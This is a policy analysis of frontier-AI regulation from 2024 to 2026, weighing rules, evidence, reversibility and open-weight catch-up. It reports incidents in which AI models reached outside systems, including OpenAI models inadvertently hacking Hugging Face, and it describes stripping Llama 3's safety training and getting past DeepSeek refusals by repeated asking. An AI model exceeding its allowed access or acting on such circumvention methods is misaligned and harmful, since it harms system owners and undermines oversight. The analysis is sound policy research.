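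On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
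- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a vague reference to future laws or regulations keeps open the possibility of a tougher regime. The reference includes no date and no event that would prompt a law. The auditors' reports go to company boards instead of the government, so even an alarming audit may not inform a later decision about regulation.

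On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. Dunne says the draft would apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationwide and add rules modelled on product-safety law.

### Amodei's proposals and the president's reply

The clearest written case for gathering information before regulating comes from a company, Anthropic. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) why it did not press for stricter laws earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. Legislation might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

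Amodei now thinks that this evidence has arrived, chiefly because the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. The essay proposes compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could block a model that failed. This is how option value is supposed to work, with a light measure first and a binding one once its target is clear. However, Amodei identified the decisive finding only after it had appeared, so a sceptic in 2024 could not have known which result would count.

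In September Amodei asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and on 30 November turned that request into principles for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Of the five principles, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors and technologists, gives this account:

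| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision |
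| A speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds above which training or deployment stops unless safety and security have improved to match |

The first and third principles are mainly information measures, while the speed limit and the pacing rule are precautionary. The pacing rule also includes a threshold, chosen in advance, at which a restriction begins, which the governments' own policies lack. Gan's simulation of a risk ceiling gives some reason to want such a threshold early, since most of the danger in the simulation builds up in the last few months.

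Anthropic has a large financial interest in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. A slowdown that binds all developers could protect its lead, and compliance costs would burden smaller firms more.

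Anthropic's voluntary steps are some evidence that it isn't acting purely out of self-interest. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Parekh reports that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei says that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. But the company will wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic is accepting at most a quarter of the delay it would like the law to impose, which suggests that competition limits it more than doubt about the danger does.

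Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

Trump rejected the September proposal within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he answered calls for guardrails by saying the country needs only a smart president. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he saw efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy.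 The November version also met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Neither of Trump's arguments relies on ambiguity about the risk. Calling the risk a hoax rules out the high probabilities that make a decision ambiguous. If winning the race matters more than anything else, the odds of harm affect the decision only if they are very high.

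### How much evidence should a rule need?

Policy advisers disagree about whether weak evidence is a good reason for governments to postpone AI rules. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for firm evidence an "evidence dilemma". Ziosi and colleagues use the same idea to justify SB 53 and add that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies.

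Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that evidence should guide regulation and that governments should therefore speed up the production of evidence. They want incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. SB 53 resembles this programme, as expected given that the co-authors include Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, who led the California study.

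Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure. AI companies also control much of the evidence and can benefit from its absence, as tobacco companies did when they called for more research to delay regulation. The paper recommends that governments adopt rules about process early, such as registration, documentation and outside assessment. These rules need little proof of harm because their purpose is to find out whether harm is likely.

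Both papers support many of the same information measures, but they disagree about rules that restrict what developers may do. The earlier example of a rule that is worth adopting once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent illustrates Casper and colleagues' complaint. Suppose the regulator thinks the probability is 5 percent but will act only on proof that danger is more likely than not. The rule is already worth adopting, yet the regulator waits for evidence at least 19 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is harmless.

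But if the rule prevents only a tenth of the harm, it is worth adopting only above 10 percent, and the regulator is right not to adopt it yet. The case for a high standard is therefore stronger for evidence that a rule works than for evidence of danger, especially if the developers who would have to supply the evidence of danger also gain from the delay. Newsom's objections to SB 1047 were partly about whether the bill would work.

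### Was ambiguity the cause?

The main decisions can now be compared directly.

| Decision | Rule deferred or dropped | Information bought | Main reason given or reported | Review date or trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024: veto of SB 1047 | Safety plans filed with the state, shutdown ability, liability | Expert report, state risk studies | The bill covered the wrong models and lacked empirical analysis | None | The report in June 2025 and SB 53 in September |
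| California, 2025: SB 53 | Shutdown ability and liability, still absent | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Evidence for later policy | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 | Similar laws in New York and Illinois |
| New York, 2025–26: amended RAISE Act | Ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Consistency with California | None for the ban | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
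| European Union, 2025–26: delay to the AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses | Technical standards, but little new research on harm | Standards were not ready | December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for general-purpose models stayed in force |
| Britain, from 2024: no frontier bill | Binding duties for the most powerful models | A state testing institute | Alignment with the United States, then a broader bill | None | No bill by the end of 2025 |
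| United States, 2026: June order and September accord | Compulsory testing and power to block releases | Voluntary early access, classified benchmarks, audits for company boards | Competition and faith in self-policing | None | A bipartisan draft bill is in circulation |

The models lead us to expect that a regulator facing moderate ambiguity will gather information while it postpones a rule. But other explanations could account for the same pattern, and each makes a more specific prediction.

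| Explanation | What the government should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is waiting to learn | Fund studies, set a date, and name the finding that would lead to a rule | It ignores the findings when they arrive |
| Lobbying | Drop the duties that cost companies most and keep the cheap ones | Companies lose on an expensive duty |
| International competition | Refuse limits whatever the tests show, unless rivals accept them too | It adopts strict limits alone |
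| A dispute over jurisdiction | Argue about which government should act, or copy another's law | Delay continues once the dispute is over |
| Doubt that the rule would work | Object to the design and look for a better one | It later accepts a rule with the same flaw |

No government in the comparison shows all three signs of waiting to learn. The California veto, the New York amendment, British policy and federal policy each show only the first, since they funded or required evidence. SB 53 shows the first two, although its yearly review covers definitions, not whether stricter duties are justified. The European delay has a date but funded little or no research on harm.

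Paying for evidence is the least informative sign, because a study costs a government very little and a politician who has already decided against a rule can commission one as cover. A missing date also proves little, because in Auster and colleagues' model even people who are honestly trying to learn may stop at an unpredictable moment. Those people still know what proof they are looking for, so the most informative sign is a government's failure to name the finding it is waiting for. This failure appears in every case that defers a limit on frontier models. Governments may avoid naming a finding because it would limit their later choices, but that is already a political motive for delay.

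California offers the strongest evidence that ambiguity caused postponement. Newsom cited uncertainty as a reason, commissioned advice and, within four months of receiving the advice, signed a law that followed much of it. Lobbying explains at least as well as ambiguity which duties survived, since SB 1047's opponents had objected to its liability provisions and the law that passed had none. Doubt about the rule's design explains less than the veto message implies, because the new law also used a size threshold. All three probably mattered, and ambiguity probably did most to shape the form of the compromise, because it made people who disagreed about the danger more willing to support a law that would produce evidence.

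Competition better explains the postponement in Washington. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a president who sees AI as a contest with China, and a Congress that is too divided to act. The federal government responded to new evidence in 2026, but only with voluntary measures. The June order came after Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks, and the accord followed a series of incidents in which models reached outside systems. This evidence seems to have made the government want more information without moving it closer to a binding limit.

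The jurisdiction dispute is real, but it cannot explain the federal delay, because Congress could end the dispute by passing its own law. It better explains what happened in New York, where the governor cut back a state law to match another state's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States can converge because they have learned the same lessons, but also because it is convenient to copy a law that industry has already accepted.

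Rules that governments adopted despite ambiguity are just as important for the test. The EU's duties for general-purpose models came into force while experts' estimates of catastrophe still differed by orders of magnitude. The duties are partly meant to gather information, but they also require developers to reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. China has required security assessments before the public release of many generative AI services since 2023. That rule is weaker evidence of precaution about catastrophe, because control of political content was one of its main aims. The EU, Britain and the United States faced about the same scientific uncertainty, but the EU imposed binding duties, Britain set up a testing institute without passing a law, and the United States relied on voluntary promises. The uncertainty therefore cannot explain why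 their policies differed.

Ambiguity could still have delayed rules everywhere by a similar amount, and half a dozen cases are too few to rule that out. A better test would hold the evidence roughly constant while the politics changed. The United States will soon come close to such a test, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in a second newsletter. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum for the states instead of replacing their rules. If Congress passes compulsory testing that year while the range of credible risk estimates is as wide as it is now, a shortage of votes will look like the better explanation for the earlier delay. If Congress holds hearings and orders more studies, but again names no finding that would lead to a rule, the new majority will have to explain what information it is waiting for.

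## Observation: what became harder to undo while rules were pending

How long a legislature can safely wait for information depends on what it could still undo afterwards. Under the lock-in condition, even a small chance of permanent harm can outweigh the value of a good study. While governments were deciding on rules between 2024 and 2026, AI companies released hosted models, published weights and built data centres. Some of these steps are much easier to reverse than others.

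| Step | What people can still undo | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a hosted model | Access, safeguards and the model itself | Harm already done |
| Publishing a model's weights | Very little | Copies and modified versions |
| Losing weights to a thief | The theft, if someone catches it before the thief shares the files | Any copies the thief passes on |
| Building AI into everyday work | Each use, at a cost that rises as staff and older systems go | Time and skills lost in the meantime |
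| Building data centres | How the owner uses the chips | Most of the money spent |
| Adopting a rule | The legal duty | Compliance spending, and products that never appeared |

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. When the company tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still get through, but OpenAI can tighten the safeguards after release.

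Switching off a model does not repair harm it has already done, so the release of a hosted model is reversible only if somebody notices the problem quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents.

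### Published weights and their safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still affects ordinary users, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

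Getting past a model's safeguards can take very little time. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 on a single graphics processor, in one minute for the small version and half an hour for the large one. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused cyber tasks from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals without retraining it, by asking a few more times.

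Safeguards may last longer if a model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, but it could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks, because they require skills close to those of ordinary programming.

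Publishing weights has benefits. AISI points out that users can run open-weight models privately and cheaply, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the July breach.

A developer that holds back its weights can still publish them later, though some months of these benefits would be lost. An American or British ban on publication would achieve less, because the strongest open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026 came from Chinese companies.

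### How soon open-weight models catch up

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

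Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the lag on an index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. For cyber abilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so the figure for private ones is probably the better guide.

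These averages can hide an early success. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights later that month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network, in one of ten attempts, about three months after the first closed model completed it. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

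Kimi K3 was therefore much less reliable, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten would succeed. Ten tries with one success are too few to establish that rate, and defenders of a real network might notice the failures.

### Theft, dependence and data centres

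Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights. The effects of a theft are not always permanent, because the thief may keep the files secret or fail to copy them in full. But the developer would rarely know whether either was the case, so a regulator should not treat a closed model as fully reversible.

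Economic dependence grows gradually, with no single moment when it becomes hard to undo. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many complained. OpenAI had complete technical control over the model and still found it difficult to withdraw. A hospital that had rebuilt its records around a model would have much more to lose than those customers did. Martimort and Guillouet's fixed cap is most useful for this gradual lock-in.

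Data centres are the weakest case of the three. Their owners can use the same chips for customers, safety research or more capable models, so a new building does not commit society to any one of these uses. The money has been spent, however, and owners with debts to repay have a strong reason to oppose limits on use. With more chips, a developer can also resume rapid progress sooner after a pause. But large data centres are easy to find and use a lot of electricity, which makes a limit on training easier to enforce.

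### Eight months of cyber tests

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended, with about 20 computers | Hardened, with separate corporate, management and research areas |
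| Deliberately planted route in | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | None | Protection software on the computers |
| People responding to the attack | None | None |
| Model's safeguards | Disabled for the closed models | Disabled |

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models in the Zero Energy test started with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. They had to take control of the research area by recovering a coded form of its administrator's password. AISI gave them this objective but no other help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

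Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. But AISI may also have underestimated the danger, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

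The test shows that these models can find a way into a hardened network when nobody has planted one, but it does not show that they could defeat a company whose security staff were watching. It is also relevant to theft, because the models' target was the part of the network where the simulated company did sensitive commercial research.

For a regulator that postpones rules to gather information, the speed of the change may matter more than the test result itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI's experts spent five months building the test, Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer. CSO Online's *AI cyberattackers are getting better faster* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that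 the difficulty of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months in November 2025, and faster by February. A testing institute can keep up only if it starts building the next test before models have beaten the current one.

### Can a law arrive in time?

A legislature that began work only after seeing a test result would probably be too late to affect the first open-weight model with the same ability. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from four to ten months. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, and New York's law will take effect about 19 months after the legislature first voted on it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

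If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability to Astra would appear between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's planned release in September 2026. With a ten-month lag, it would appear in July 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warns that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

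Governments can shorten the legal delay by passing a law in advance and letting an agency apply it once a model crosses a threshold. Executive action is even faster, but The Next Web reports that the voluntary American framework for reviewing models did not yet cover open-weight models.

Organisations that run vulnerable systems can also use the lag to prepare, without any new law. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is weaker evidence than AISI's measurements because some signatories sell tools that defenders would buy, but both indicate the same timescale.

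### A precaution that came before public harm

In one case, encryption, governments and companies did act before the public was harmed. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and in a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither result affected systems in use.

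On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affected the security of some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cyber agency confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid.

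On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies told the government before the public and withheld their methods. They also now plan to move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Delay does permanent harm here even if no attack has happened yet, because better encryption cannot protect messages that have already been copied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

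There was some doubt about the replacement too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company saw no practical break but was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. The NSA advised operators to build systems in which they can easily replace one encryption method with another. Operators who might otherwise wait because of such doubt can then act now without depending on either method permanently.

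Precaution was unusually easy here. The new standards already existed, and an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Experts can check a mathematical weakness in a way that nobody can yet check a model's intentions. Most of the organisations that pay for the change also benefit from it, and none of the government's measures restricted AI development. The case is therefore good evidence that governments can act early when the finding is decisive and a remedy is ready, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if the remedy meant limiting AI companies.

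### What early rules lock in

Rules can also do damage that repeal does not undo, such as keeping developers from building useful products. The best measurements of this come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They estimate that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have been worth little or have misused personal data, and the study does not put a value on the privacy users gained.

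The evidence on incumbents is more mixed. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer such suppliers for European visitors, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Both overall changes disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted in advertising. The advantage for large firms was a real drawback, but it was not permanent across most of that market.

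Most available figures on the cost of AI rules are forecasts. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act. That amount is trivial for a frontier developer but could keep a small firm out of the market. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because most of its duties apply only to large developers. The GDPR results are therefore a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, but a better one to what might happen if every AI developer needed a licence.

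Sunset clauses are meant to make rules easier to reverse, but legislatures sometimes extend the rules or make them permanent. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament had extended it four times by 2021. The ten-year American ban on certain assault weapons did expire on schedule, in 2004.

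These examples are too few to give a general success rate, and renewal is not always a failure, because legislators may still think the rule is needed. But the examples show that a regulator should not assume an expiry date will end an unnecessary rule. Even when it does, society avoids only future compliance costs.

### Asbestos and the cost of waiting for proof

Asbestos shows how damaging delay can be when harm appears long after exposure. In *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 review by the European Environment Agency, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings back to 1898, when a British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust. Britain introduced dust controls for part of the industry in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men with long exposure had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos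 until 1999.

The review cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of illness, and saved about €19 billion in building and compensation costs, by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. By 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven. Asbestos diseases often take decades to develop, so the people who would fall ill in the 1990s had already breathed in the dust by the time the evidence was conclusive.

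The asbestos case resembles AI only partly. Asbestos harmed people slowly and left evidence in their bodies, so researchers could eventually measure the risk. A regulator waiting for similar evidence about a sudden loss of control might never get useful early cases to study. Asbestos is also well known because the warnings about it were right, so it is a poor guide to how often early warnings are right.

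### Recombinant DNA and a precaution that loosened

Biologists took a more reversible approach in the 1970s, when they first learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety conditions. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned a few experiments and set containment requirements for the rest according to their estimated danger.

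The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria, so the precaution did not prevent the technology's first major medical use. It did slow some of the work. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene.

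The guidelines were easy to loosen partly because they were conditions on public research funding, which an agency could amend without a new law. The scientists affected had also proposed the pause themselves, and few companies had invested in the field. Frontier AI developers have much more money at stake and depend less on public grants. The case is therefore better evidence for adaptable rules than for expecting AI companies to keep to a voluntary pause.

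### When postponing a ban was right

The artificial sweetener saccharin is an example of successful delay. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban for further study, required a warning label in the meantime, and repeatedly extended the suspension. Researchers eventually found that the cancers arose through a process that does not apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000.

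Congress paid for research, kept a mild measure in place and retained the power to act, as a regulator in the earlier models should when evidence is informative and lock-in is unlikely. If saccharin had been dangerous, some people would have developed cancer during the delay. Congress could still have stopped sales at any time, but a government can't recall an AI model's weights once they are published.

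In their chapter of the European Environment Agency's second review, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and concluded that only four really were: saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize, and the American response to swine flu in 1976. The swine flu case shows that precaution can itself do irreversible harm. The government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

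Four out of 88 is not the share of precautionary rules that prove unnecessary, because Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had already chosen and judged them with hindsight. They also did not count a case as a false alarm while the science was unresolved. A rule that ends exposure to a product often ends the best source of evidence about its safety, so some unnecessary rules may never be identified. Useful products that never reached the market are even less likely to be counted.

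If critics of precaution chose the reviewed cases as their best examples and only four proved to be false alarms, false alarms are probably less common than the critics suggest. How much this matters to a regulator depends on how much a rule costs relative to the harm it would prevent. A rule that costs a hundredth of that harm is worth adopting even if 98 of every 100 alarms are false, but one that costs half as much as the harm is worth adopting only if most alarms are real.

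### Signs that delay is becoming costly

A regulator that postpones a rule can track several measurements to see whether waiting is still affordable.

| What to watch | Evidence so far | What would make waiting safer |
|---|---|---|
| How far open-weight models lag, compared with the time needed to apply a rule | Four to ten months, against a year or more for recent laws | A longer lag, or a law already in place that an agency can apply quickly |
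| How long a new test lasts | Models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it | Tests that remain difficult for a year or more |
| How long safeguards on published weights last | Minutes for Llama 3, and a few repeated requests for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Safeguards that survive months of determined attack |
| How quickly developers notice harm outside tests | About seven months for one Anthropic incident | Reliable detection within hours or days |
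| Whether companies can withdraw a model | OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it | Important users who regularly practise switching to another system |

The regulator should also watch for harmful effects of its own rules. Warning signs would include small developers leaving the market and legislators renewing a rule without examining new evidence. If a rule has few such effects and an agency can loosen it easily, there is less to gain by postponing it.

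The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the most useful of these measurements, because several organisations already publish it and it has a natural threshold, which is the time needed to apply a rule. If the lag is shorter than that, a regulator who sees a dangerous result from a closed model cannot act in time to prevent the release of an open-weight equivalent. For cyber abilities, the lag is already too short for any rule that still needs a new law, unless legislators act much faster than they did in 2025.
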